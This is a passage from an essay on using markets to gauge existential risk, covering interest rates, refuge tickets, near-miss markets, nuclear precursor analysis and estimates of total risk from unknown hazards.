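One person's savings reveal little, but an economy's total savings affect the interest rate. If enough people expected extinction, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise the rate.

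Consider a one-year loan. A lender gives up a dollar today for 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the interest rate above inflation. Impatience, at rate ρ, divides the value of next year's dollar by 1 + ρ. The chance of being alive to spend it multiplies that value by 1 − h, where h is the hazard rate. If people's consumption grows at rate g, an extra dollar will also matter less to them, which multiplies its value by (1 + g)⁻ᶿ. As before, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The lender is willing to lend when

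(1 + r) × (1 − h) × (1 + g)⁻ᶿ / (1 + ρ) = 1

and when all the rates are small this comes to

r ≈ ρ + h + θg

This is the earlier discounting formula with a separate term, the hazard rate, for extinction. The interest rate equals impatience plus the hazard rate plus the product of growth and aversion to unequal consumption.

With impatience at 1 percent, a hazard rate of 0.1 percent, growth of 1.5 percent and θ at 1.5, the interest rate should be about 3.35 percent. It would rise to 5.25 percent if lenders came to believe that the hazard rate was 2 percent, or if they kept the old hazard rate but expected growth of about 2.8 percent. Either belief makes a future dollar less valuable, so the interest rate alone can't show whether lenders expect a higher risk of extinction or faster growth. Forecasters could try to subtract the effect of expected growth, but they would need to know θ and rely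 on surveys of what lenders believe.

Interest rates for different periods can at least help show when investors expect a catastrophe. As with futures prices for perishable goods, bonds that mature after the feared date should lose value relative to bonds that mature before it. But an expected economic boom on that date could produce the same pattern.

The confusion would matter if a futarchy used bond prices to compare policies. It might run two conditional markets in government bonds, one if the state signs a treaty and one if it doesn't. If the treaty would cut the hazard rate from 0.2 to 0.1 percent a year and raise growth by 0.1 percentage points, the lower hazard would reduce the interest rate by 0.1 points and the faster growth would raise it by 0.15. The rate would be 0.05 points higher with the treaty, so officials who took high rates as a sign of danger would reject a policy that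 made the country both safer and richer.

In 2007, Yudkowsky proposed a market based on this sort of exchange. According to a comment under Fox's post, Hanson pointed out that the factors that set an interest rate are hard to separate, and Yudkowsky dropped the idea.

### Evidence from bond markets

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the ambiguity to study when investors expect AI to transform the world, for better or worse. They consider AI that raises global growth above 30 percent a year, which they call aligned, and AI that causes human extinction, which they call unaligned. Expecting either should raise long-term real interest rates, so low rates would be evidence that investors expect neither.

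Much of Chow and colleagues' new evidence concerns growth. They use inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so investors can read the real interest rate directly. Their data start in 1985 for the United Kingdom, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. At horizons of 10, 15 and 20 years, higher real rates tended to come before faster GDP growth. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the observations overlap. The overlap is severe for the United States at the 20-year horizon, because data from 1999 to 2022 allow at most four year-end readings with a full 20 years of later growth, and those four periods share most of their years.

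They therefore add further tests. One compares changes in real rates with changes in economists' long-term growth forecasts, and another uses new patents as a source of unexpected news about growth. They also calculate real rates for 89 countries over about 30 years by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from the interest rates on ordinary bonds. In these tests, too, higher expected growth is associated with higher real rates.

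The claim that the prospect of extinction reduces saving rests on economic theory and on earlier research into how mortality affects saving. That research may not fully apply, because a person who expects to die early can still save for her children, while someone who expects extinction has nobody to save for. If anything, the prospect of extinction should reduce saving more than ordinary mortality risk does.

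Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Faster growth would raise company profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would also lower share prices. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer interest rates, and they use long-term ones because short-term rates also reflect the business cycle, in which high rates can slow growth.

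In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They offered two explanations: transformative AI was unlikely in that period, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

Even if investors are right, a low interest rate is only weak evidence that extinction is unlikely. In the formula, the hazard rate can't exceed the interest rate unless another term is negative. Suppose the thirty-year real rate is 2 percent. If impatience and growth contributed nothing, the hazard rate could be as high as 2 percent a year, or a 45 percent chance of extinction over thirty years. Realistic values for impatience and growth would lower this estimate, but it would then depend on the values chosen. A government choosing between hazard rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent would learn almost nothing from the interest rate.

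Investors also have only a conditional incentive to correct an interest rate that is too low. A trader who fears extinction can sell borrowed thirty-year bonds and buy them back after their price falls. If the interest rate rises from 2 to 4 percent, a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years loses about 44 percent of its price, and the trader makes a large profit. But being right about extinction earns the trader nothing unless other investors become frightened, or begin to expect a boom, while there is still time to spend the money.

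One commenter on *Futarchy fix* doubted that real markets reflect such dangers even where a perfect market would, and cited the Dow Jones share index around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a discouraging example. But share prices are a noisy measure, and one crisis isn't enough to show whether investors misjudged the risk or expected both sides to back down.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) later questioned the link between AI and high interest rates, arguing that the type of economic growth can matter a great deal. An extra dollar will mean less to people in 2045 if they just have more of what they have now. But if they can buy a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, they may want that dollar very much, and today's savers may put more money aside to afford it.

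Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives another reason why interest rates might rise. In his model, AI takes over work, and the income workers earned goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete for wealth beforehand. Maresca calculates that this competition can raise rates substantially even under moderate assumptions. A rise could therefore reflect this competition as well as fear or expected growth.

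The interest rate might also fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do most human work. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent. Unlike the simple formula, the model allows for differences between people. Average consumption can grow quickly while many people face a real chance of losing their wages, and people who fear a loss save more. A fall in rates could then hide a rise in the hazard rate, so even the weak ceiling on extinction risk would no longer hold.

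### The incentive to cause rare events

Prices would be easier to interpret if exchanges offered contracts on smaller disasters, which traders could survive, rather than on extinction. But a trader who can profit from a disaster may have a reason to cause it.

*Futarchy fix* calls this the "entropy-market problem". Suppose a contract trades at 10 cents and pays $1 if a dam fails. A saboteur who can make the dam fail buys it at 10 cents and makes a profit of 900 percent. An engineer who can make sure the dam holds buys the opposite contract at 90 cents and earns about 11 percent. The difference is larger for rarer disasters. At a price of 1 cent, the saboteur's profit is 99 times his stake, and the engineer earns about 1 percent.

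The essay offers two partial remedies. The first requires buyers of the cheap contract to deposit extra money, which they get back whatever happens. With a deposit of 80 cents, both sides put in 90 cents. Someone who shifts the chance of failure by 5 percentage points in either direction can then expect to gain 5 cents on 90. This removes the advantage of small acts of sabotage, but a saboteur who makes failure certain still doubles his money, while an engineer who makes it impossible earns 11 percent. Traders could also undo the rule by borrowing against the deposit, since they are certain to get it back.

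In the second remedy, the exchange lends the engineer 80 of her 90 cents. She stakes 10 cents of her own and gains 10 if the dam holds, so both she and the saboteur can double their money. If the exchange makes the loan from the other side's deposits, those deposits are no longer safe, and outsiders are less willing to lend against them. Honest forecasters also earn less from rare events, a drawback noted in the essay. Someone who discovers a flaw in the dam that everyone else has missed can make at most 100 percent instead of 900. This weakens the incentive to look for unknown hazards, which the system needs people to do.

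A contract that pays out if humanity goes extinct gives nobody a financial reason to cause extinction, because the winnings would be worthless. After a milder disaster, money keeps its value, so the price of a contract on that disaster is more informative, but traders can also profit more by causing it.

Readers of Fox's post disagreed about how much this matters. One predicted that a large financial incentive for catastrophe would soon lead wicked people to do something horrible, and pointed to sport, where gamblers bribe or injure competitors. Another answered that anyone can already buy oil futures, bet against oil companies and blow up a pipeline, yet terrorists had not begun to fund themselves this way. The first reader replied that criminals in rich countries prefer safer methods, such as fraud, but conceded that there was little to fear from bets on events too large for a small group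 to influence. By this test, a market in asteroid impacts would be safe but one in disease outbreaks would not, since a single laboratory might be able to start an outbreak.

A trader can also manipulate a futarchy without causing a disaster. A commenter on *Futarchy fix* describes a rich trader who bets that a policy will have terrible results. If the bet lowers the price enough, the government rejects the policy, the exchange cancels the trades, and the trader gets the money back and can do it again. Other traders could push the price back up, but they profit only if the government adopts the policy.

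Another commenter suggests having investors back policies directly. The government would choose a policy at random, with better odds for those that had attracted more money, and backers of the chosen policy would lose money if it turned out badly. No one could then block a policy for free. But the government would sometimes adopt a policy that most investors thought could cause extinction, and if it did, no one would be left to collect the backers' losses.

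## Refuge tickets and bets on near misses

A place in a good shelter becomes more useful as a disaster gets closer, unlike winnings from a bet on extinction. Hanson therefore proposes in *Refuge Markets* that people who want to bet on catastrophe trade tickets to shelters. Under a rival proposal, traders bet on events that come close to disaster but leave everyone alive to collect.

### A shelter and a hotel

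Hanson first imagined a refuge in a mine, with eighty residents and enough food and power for years. Forty residents would be expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten would be technicians and thirty would be amateurs. The refuge would stay locked to protect against pandemics, except when it opened every six months for supplies and new residents. Its organisers would auction tickets for the amateur places years ahead and subsidise a market where holders could resell them. Ticket sales wouldn't cover the cost, so somebody else would have to pay for the information the market produced and for improving humanity's chance of survival.

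Hanson's later post *Compare Refuge, Resort* has a simpler design. A $2 million shelter could give 36 people air, water, food and power for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Nearby is a "resort" that is about as comfortable but offers little protection, perhaps a cheap airport hotel with the shelter dug underneath. A ticket holder checks in at the hotel on the date printed on her ticket, and staff take her down to the shelter. Experts decide whether a disaster is bad enough to seal the doors, and anyone inside then stays until the doors reopen.

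Comparing the two tickets reveals what people will pay for safety. Suppose a night at the hotel costs $100, and a woman values her survival at $10 million, in the same sense as the value of a statistical life. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that night in which the shelter would save her and the hotel would not, the shelter is worth an extra $100 to her. She should pay about $200 for the refuge ticket. In general,

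refuge price / resort price = 1 + pV/r

where p is the chance that the refuge saves the holder's life, V is the value she puts on survival and r is the price of the resort ticket.

This ratio is more sensitive to danger than an interest rate. If the shelter protected against every hazard, a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year would put p at about 1 in 365,000 per night and the ratio at 1.27. At a hazard rate of 0.2 percent, the ratio would be 1.55. That increase would raise interest rates by only a tenth of a percentage point.

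To compare policies, the organisers sell tickets that are valid only under a stated condition. Hanson's example is a geo-engineering programme, a large-scale attempt to alter the climate. If traders see a 30 percent chance that the programme will start, a resort ticket valid only in that case should sell for about $30. If the matching refuge ticket sells for $42, the ratio of refuge price to resort price is 1.4. Suppose that, among tickets valid only without the programme, the resort ticket sells for $70 and the refuge ticket for $112, a ratio of 1.6. The lower ratio with the programme means traders expect it to make a serious disaster less likely. The chance of adoption affects both prices in a pair equally, so it cancels out of the ratio.

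The organisers don't have to estimate the danger themselves. If they only want to know which policy is safer, they don't need to know V either, as long as it is the same under both policies. A welfare measure needs more than this ranking, because it has to weigh survival against income. If ticket holders value survival at $5 million instead of $10 million, a ratio of 2 means a nightly risk of 2 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

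### What else changes the price

Hanson lists other influences on the price of a refuge ticket: interest rates, general wealth, the local economy, the supply of similar places, and the risks that the holder can't get there in time or that the administrators won't let her in. Dividing by the resort price is meant to correct for the first three, and it works well for interest rates. If a dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, then for a night ten years away, a refuge ticket sells for $136 instead of $200 and a resort ticket for $68 instead of $100, so the ratio is still 2.

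The correction for wealth is rougher. Suppose a policy makes people richer without changing the risk, so that the hotel charges $150 and guests value survival at $20 million. The refuge ticket is then worth $350, and the ratio rises to 2.33. Officials who took the higher ratio as a sign of danger would reject a harmless policy, as they might if they misread bond prices.

Some ticket holders may be unable to arrive in time, so Hanson would sell several tickets to each place, ranked by priority. If the first-priority holder doesn't arrive in time, the refuge gives the place to the second-priority holder, and so on. The total price of the tickets to a place should then depend less on how hard it is to travel.

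He isn't sure how to correct for the supply of places. If there are only thirty, the buyers may all value survival at $10 million or more. If investors build thousands, the last buyer may value survival at only $3 million, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.3 even though the danger is the same.

The most serious doubt is whether a ticket would get its holder into a refuge. A commenter on *Refuge Markets* predicted that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, those in power would confiscate all the tickets, and the judges meant to enforce the contracts might change their priorities. Fox adds that tickets matter only in futures where shelters help, there is time to reach one, and people still honour tickets.

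Hanson answers that the market needs only a substantial chance that the staff will honour a ticket. If that chance is 50 percent under every policy, the extra price of refuge tickets halves under every policy and the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking can go wrong only if the chance depends on the policy, and he asks which policies could plausibly have that effect. One candidate is a risky defence plan that comes with a law allowing ministers to requisition private shelters. Suppose guaranteed protection would be worth $60 a night with the plan and $40 without it. If ticket holders expect to get in half the time with the plan and 90 percent of the time without it, they will pay only $30 with the plan and $36 without it, so the dangerous plan will look safer.

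In the discussion of *Compare Refuge, Resort*, a commenter made a more general objection about options, which are contracts that give their owner a right to trade later on fixed terms. The option's underlying asset is the end of the world "plus a lot of other stuff", and without prices for all the other stuff, any probability inferred from the option is biased. A refuge ticket resembles an option on a bed, so the objection applies to it too. The bias could change how policies rank only if it differs between them, and the examples of wealth and confiscation show that it may.

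### Whose survival the ticket measures

A ticket buyer cares whether the refuge would save her own life. She would value a ticket equally whether she faced a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone outside or a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills a tenth of the people outside. Both cases produce a ratio of 2, although only the first threatens humanity.

Hanson's remedy is to build several levels of refuge, some of which withstand only mild disasters. If a ticket to a weak refuge sells for $180 and one to an equally comfortable strong refuge for $200, the extra $20 pays for protection against disasters that only the strong one withstands. If survival is worth $10 million, that implies the chance of such a disaster is about 1 in 500,000 per night.

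Even the strong refuge may save its guests without saving humanity. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, uses the working assumption that humanity needs a hundred survivors living fairly close together. On that assumption, a shelter for 36 would be too small on its own. A guest could live out her natural life there while humanity died out, and her ticket would have cost the same as if humanity had survived. Hanson also suggests that refuges may have to be isolated, well defended or secret so that desperate outsiders don't loot them, which would be hard to achieve in an airport hotel.

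### Disasters that the refuge doesn't survive

Ticket prices don't reflect the risk of a disaster that would destroy both the shelter and the hotel, because nobody will pay extra for the shelter on account of it. *More on Foreseeing Existential Risks* gives the example of a bomb shelter in a flood.

Suppose a legislature is choosing between two research programmes. On any given night, the first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that the shelter withstands. The second has half that chance, but also a 5 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that nobody survives, even in the shelter. The refuge ratio is 2 for the first programme and 1.5 for the second, so the legislature would choose the second, which is more than five times as dangerous. It would do so even if the administrators were honest and the correction for wealth were perfect.

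Tickets to more types of refuge would reveal traders' fears about more types of disaster. For example, the price of a ticket to a refuge on high ground would show how much traders feared a flood. But somebody would have to think of floods before building that refuge.

The builders have to foresee how people might die, but not every possible cause. A sealed shelter with its own air and food protects against a natural plague, an engineered one, or one from a laboratory that doesn't exist yet. If traders learned about such a laboratory, they could bid up the price of tickets without waiting for a legislature to add it to a list of hazards. This partly meets the 2011 post's demand for a mechanism that detects new risks. Linch's *Help us make civilizational refuges happen* also recommends refuges as protection against a wide range of existential risks, but only those from "non-agentic" sources,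 which presumably excludes an enemy who hunts for survivors.

Some disasters may kill in ways that no builder expects. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argues that neither decision theory with a fixed list of outcomes nor probabilistic risk analysis can properly handle unforeseen extinction events. Refuge tickets don't need a fixed list of causes, but engineers have to choose what a refuge's walls will withstand before any trader can bet.

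### Optimists can be wrong for longer

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong argues that people's irrationality about existential risk is a bigger problem than the difficulty of collecting on bets about it. As with policies A and B, betting losses correct people who worry too much but seldom those who worry too little.

Suppose a disaster that leaves markets working has a true chance of 0.1 percent a year. One trader knows this, and another thinks the chance is zero. Each year the first pays the second $500 for a contract that pays $1 million if the disaster happens that year. The first trader gains $500 a year on average, but there is a 95 percent chance that fifty years will pass without the disaster, leaving him with a loss of $25,000. Anyone who judged the two by their results would then trust the trader who was wrong about the risk. A third trader, who thinks the risk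 is 1 percent and pays $5,000 a year for the contract, would probably lose $250,000 over the same period, though he may well give up long before it ends.

Refuge tickets give optimists little more reason to correct themselves. Someone who doesn't buy a ticket because they think it's a waste of money loses out only if the disaster happens, the staff honour other people's tickets, and those left outside fare worse than those inside.

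Chen, Joslin and Tran (2012), in *Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, find a related effect in a model of rare economic disasters. When investors disagree about the danger, optimists take on risk from pessimists, and a few optimists are enough to sharply reduce the extra return that investors demand for bearing disaster risk. This extra return can rise dramatically after a disaster, when the optimists can no longer take on as much risk. Chen and colleagues warn against estimating the chance of disaster from asset prices, because those prices mostly reflect the beliefs of a few optimists.

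Real prediction markets often err in the other direction. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were fairly accurate shortly before an event but overstated the chance of unlikely events far in the future. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, studied Kalshi, a licensed American exchange, and found that cheap contracts won too rarely for buyers to break even. In a later version, Bürgi and colleagues show that modest disagreement and a small tendency to overstate small probabilities are enough to reproduce the pattern.

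These results don't refute Armstrong, whose point is about how traders learn. But they mean that officials can't assume the market price of an existential risk is too low and simply adjust it upward. Officials would need to know whether the optimists or the buyers of long shots had more influence in that market, and they have no past results to check for a disaster that has never happened.

### Betting on what nearly happened

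Armstrong suggests a market in near misses, an idea he had heard before but couldn't trace. His examples are a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, and the rates of nuclear and biotechnology accidents. Such events happen repeatedly and leave traders alive, so someone who expects two laboratory accidents a year when there are ten will lose money as regularly as someone who expects fifty.

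A futarchy could use this market directly. One contract might pay according to the number of laboratory accidents in the year after a new safety law takes effect, and another according to the number without the law. Within two years, exchanges could settle the contract whose condition was met, and nobody would have to put a value on survival or build a shelter.

They would, however, need an honest count of near misses. Governments and laboratories have good reason to hide their mistakes, and they would have more if each mistake lowered the official measure of welfare. A law that made accident reports secret would appear to improve safety, while better telescopes would appear to reduce it because astronomers would notice more passing asteroids.

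Even an honest count isn't yet a chance of extinction. Three numbers are necessary:

yearly risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe × chance that the catastrophe kills everyone

The market estimates only the first.

For asteroids, geometry gives a good estimate of how many near misses there are for each impact. The Moon is about sixty Earth radii away, so a disc reaching that far has 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. If asteroids arrive on random paths, roughly one hits the Earth for every 3,600 that pass within the Moon's distance. The true share is slightly higher because gravity pulls some of them in. Astronomers can use this ratio to estimate the rate of impacts from near misses without first assuming what that rate is. They still have to estimate how large an asteroid would need to be to kill everyone.

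War has no such geometry, and the LessWrong essay *What we could learn from the frequency of near misses* instead uses a ratio from industry. Some industrial research finds 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, while other surveys find 300, 600 or even 3,000. The essay uses 100, assumes about one near miss a year that could have led to a global catastrophe, and concludes that such a catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

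A commenter applied the same method to nuclear winter. The world had spent about 44 of the previous 70 years in a cold war, or 63 years per century. Assuming one near miss in each cold-war year and one nuclear winter per 100 near misses, the commenter put the risk at 63 percent per century. That figure is actually the expected number of nuclear winters; the chance of at least one is about 47 percent. Assuming one near miss every ten cold-war years and one nuclear winter per 3,000 near misses, the commenter got 0.21 percent. A market in near misses could help settle how often they occur, which accounts for a factor of ten between the two estimates, but it wouldn't show how often they lead to nuclear winter, which accounts for the remaining factor of thirty.

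We can't get the ratio for extinction from history either. Humanity survived every near miss on record, but this would be true even if half of all such events killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record the fatal ones.

### How nuclear regulators weigh near misses

Nuclear power has perhaps the best system for learning from near misses. American plants must report safety failures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has inspectors permanently on site and can impose severe penalties. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes how analysts search for "precursors", events that could be part of a chain leading to severe damage to a reactor's core. The first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors.

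The analysts rate each event by the probability that it would have damaged the core. To estimate this, they start with what went wrong, such as a failure of the main water supply that carries heat away, and draw a tree whose branches show each remaining safety system working or failing. They then multiply the chances along the branches. In 1985, one precursor had a probability above 1 in 100, while three had probabilities below 1 in a billion, so the first was at least ten million times as serious as any of those three.

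Counting precursors alone would have misled the regulator. The analysts found 58 in 1980 and 1981, so the number per year had not fallen. But their estimated rate of severe core damage fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per 1,000 years of reactor operation, partly because some safety systems had become more reliable. Sattison also cautions that the methods changed too much over the years for the reports to show an overall trend in risk.

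The regulator still uses this approach. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event normally counts as a precursor if its calculated chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant one at 1 in 1,000. These calculations rely on a detailed risk model of each plant. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because plants regularly test and use their pumps. But officers have had to decide whether to believe a false warning of nuclear attack in only a few cases, under different governments and with different equipment.

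Counting disasters that have happened doesn't avoid the problem. In his chapter on catastrophe, Hanson roughly fits deaths in war to a power law, a formula in which disasters become steadily less frequent as their severity rises. He then extends it to wars that kill everyone. If a war's death toll rises with its severity until no one is left, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If people vary greatly in how well they can survive, a war severe enough to kill everyone under the first assumption kills only half of humanity, and the yearly chance that a war kills everyone falls below 1 in 3 million. Both calculations use the same record of past wars, but the assumption about survival changes the estimate more than 3,000-fold.

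For now, officials couldn't tell from traders' records on near misses whose estimates of the missing ratios, or of extinction risk, to trust. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute examined 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament. Forecasters who were more accurate on these questions didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The evidence is limited, since it covers only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and the most and least accurate groups differed little in skill.

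Without agreed ratios, officials can't tell whether a policy makes things safer. Suppose a policy would raise the number of laboratory accidents from 10 to 12 a year and reduce false missile warnings from 3 to 2. Total near misses would rise from 13 to 14. If each false warning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity and each laboratory accident a 1 in a million chance, the policy cuts the combined risk by about a third. If those chances are reversed, it raises the risk by about a fifth. Officials must choose the ratios before the betting starts, and they can't learn from the near-miss market's results that they chose badly.

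## Estimating total risk when some hazards are unknown

Officials can count near misses only for dangers they already know about. The blogger who wrote the 2011 post doubted that anyone could measure total risk without first measuring specific risks, but nobody can be sure that a list of specific risks is complete. Part of any figure for total risk therefore comes from something other than the list.

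### The remainder

If hazards are independent, the chances of surviving them multiply. Let p₁, p₂ and so on, up to pₙ, be the chances that each named hazard causes extinction in a given period, and let q, the remainder, be the chance that something else does. Total risk is then

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)(1 − q)

Suppose the named hazards together carry a risk of 1 percent. If q, the risk from unknown hazards, is zero, total risk is also 1 percent, but if q is 4 percent, total risk is about 5 percent. Better research on asteroids or nuclear war would not narrow that range. Officials who leave q out are in effect setting it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

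Toby Ord's table of risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice* includes rows for "unforeseen" and "other" risks from human activity. His figures, which Rose Hadshar sets beside more recent forecasts, are for existential catastrophe within about a century. He gave unaligned AI a chance of 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war 1 in 1,000 and all natural hazards together 1 in 10,000. His total was about one in six. Dividing the overall chance of survival, five-sixths, by the chance of surviving everything else in the table leaves about 4 percent for the "unforeseen" and "other" rows combined. Because one in six is rounded, anything from about 3 to 6 percent would fit. At 4 percent, the combined risk is larger than the entry for engineered pandemics and about 400 times the entry for all natural hazards.

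Ord had no formula for the remainder. His estimate reflects his general view of how dangerous new technology is likely to be, and the 2011 post's charge of circularity has some force here. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that readers shouldn't treat the numbers as "completely objective" and that they show only the order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, think it is reasonable to see the figures as partly guesswork. They report that critics find some of Ord's estimates too high, though a 2008 survey of specialists produced a similar total of 19 percent by 2100.

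The formula also assumes that hazards are independent. If the risk of a fatal war is 3 percent and the risk of a fatal plague is 2 percent, total risk is nearly 5 percent when the two are independent, but only 3 percent if every fatal plague starts in a fatal war. Hazards can also make each other worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins doubt that a nuclear war would kill everyone directly, but they point out that a world recovering from one might be unable to divert an asteroid. In a table with one row per hazard, that combination belongs in the remainder, so q covers unfamiliar combinations of familiar dangers as well as dangers that nobody has thought of.

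### Working down from the survival record

Adding up the risks from known hazards leaves out the unknown ones. The alternative is to start from how long humanity has lasted. Humanity has survived every natural hazard of the past 200,000 years, including any that no one has identified. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate the highest plausible risk from all natural hazards combined.

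They assume a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the rate were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the probable upper limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 percent a century.

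These calculations give the probability of the record if the rate is high, which is different from the probability that the rate is high given the record. Someone who at first thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 and a rate near zero equally likely should still give the higher rate about one chance in eleven after seeing the record. If the higher rate were instead 1 in 14,000, they should give it only about one chance in a million.

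Even under the weaker limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, natural hazards alone are too unlikely to justify the Stern Review's discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, which would require 14 times that risk.

A species' survival record is hard to use as evidence of safety, because only a species that has survived can examine it. Imagine two kinds of planet. On the safe kind, 99 of every 100 intelligent species last 200,000 years, and on the dangerous kind only 1 in 100 does. Suppose that no species can date its own fossils until it is that old. Every species that checks will then find an unbroken record of 200,000 years, so it can't tell from the record's length which kind of planet it lives on. Some philosophers would answer that it should still think it probably lives on the safe kind, because most survivors do. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues more cautiously treat the fact that someone is here to look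 as no evidence either way.

The example depends on the rule that no species can check early. Suppose instead that science can arise at any time but takes a million years on average, while extinction typically comes after a thousand years. Few species will develop science, and those that do will have done so unusually fast, so they will typically find that they have survived for about a thousand years. A species that finds it has survived for 200,000 years therefore has good reason to think its surroundings are safer than that. In the simplest model of this kind, the selection effect raises the first limit from 1 in 14,000 to at most 1 in 12,000, and the second from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000.

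The limits fail only if early science was nearly impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also look at species whose extinction wouldn't have prevented humans from being here to study it. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest extinction rate they cite for mammals implies an average species lifespan of about 560,000 years. Both figures are consistent with the limits.

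Another argument from the past is the doomsday argument, which treats our place in human history as random. If humanity is 200,000 years old and we live at a random moment in its history, there is a 2.5 percent chance that we are in the last fortieth, and so a 97.5 percent chance that humanity will last at least about another 5,100 years. Other versions give a 20 percent chance of extinction within a century. The versions differ in their assumptions about how long humanity's history is, how many people will ever live and how the risk changes over time, which are close to what the argument is used to estimate.

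### New technologies have no record

The limit on natural risk applies only to hazards that have stayed the same or become less dangerous. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so by the same one-in-ten standard, our survival rules out only an extinction risk above about 2.8 percent a year. If a five-year-old technology had carried a 37 percent risk every year, we would still have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

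Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human activity is probably the greater danger, though they admit this is more speculative. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If we assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of those odds implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit on natural risk.

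Modern life can also make natural hazards worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, or air travel might spread a disease that would once have stayed local. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's objection that the survival record doesn't reflect how natural threats would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. But given that record, anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was.

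The survival record therefore implies that one part of the remainder, the risk from undiscovered natural hazards, is very small. The other part, the risk from undiscovered technologies, could still be almost any size.

### How researchers arrive at a number

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published figures for 13 kinds of hazard. It informally rated the methods behind those figures, along with some that researchers had not yet tried on extinction.

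| Method | How it produces a number | Main weakness | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument | Treats our place in history as random | Uses little evidence about actual hazards | Very low |
| Simple models | Extend past frequencies, or multiply the chances of each step towards disaster | Analysts can draw very different figures from the same data | Low |
| Fault trees | Combine the chances that parts of a system fail | Deal poorly with failures that affect one another | Medium |
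| Bayesian networks | Link causes by conditional probabilities and update them | Depend on initial guesses when evidence is scarce | Medium to high |
| Adapted scientific models | Apply climate, disease or asteroid models to extreme cases | Most such models were built for milder cases | High |
| One person's judgement | Gives an opinion, with or without reasons | Overconfidence | Low to medium |
| Surveys | Take the median of many opinions | Experts may share the same bias | Medium |
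| Structured discussion | Lets experts see one another's reasons and revise | Experts may conform, or move to extremes | Medium to high |

Rigorous methods are usually hard to carry out, and every method scored low on at least one of the review's four criteria. In one dispute over influenza research, two groups of scientists used the same simple model. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection escapes and spreads worldwide. The two groups' answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

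About 45 percent of the sources in the review relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Few gave a margin of error. According to Beard and colleagues, researchers often leave out their uncertainty and reasoning because disclosing them would make their work easier to criticise.

Some techniques could help with unknown hazards. One is to start with a world in which everyone has died and work backwards to possible causes, repeating the exercise until no new scenarios appear. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they doubted it could happen. He then asked what properties such a disease would need. They gave useful and fairly consistent answers, and only one still called it impossible. However, nobody can tell from such an exercise how many scenarios the experts have missed.

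A very uncertain estimate can still be useful. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, discuss a study that put the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001 to 7 percent, with 90 percent confidence. They argue that the 7 percent upper bound is a reason to pay more attention, even though policymakers may dismiss so wide a range as ignorance. They also argue that officials who only want to rank dangers often don't need a precise figure.

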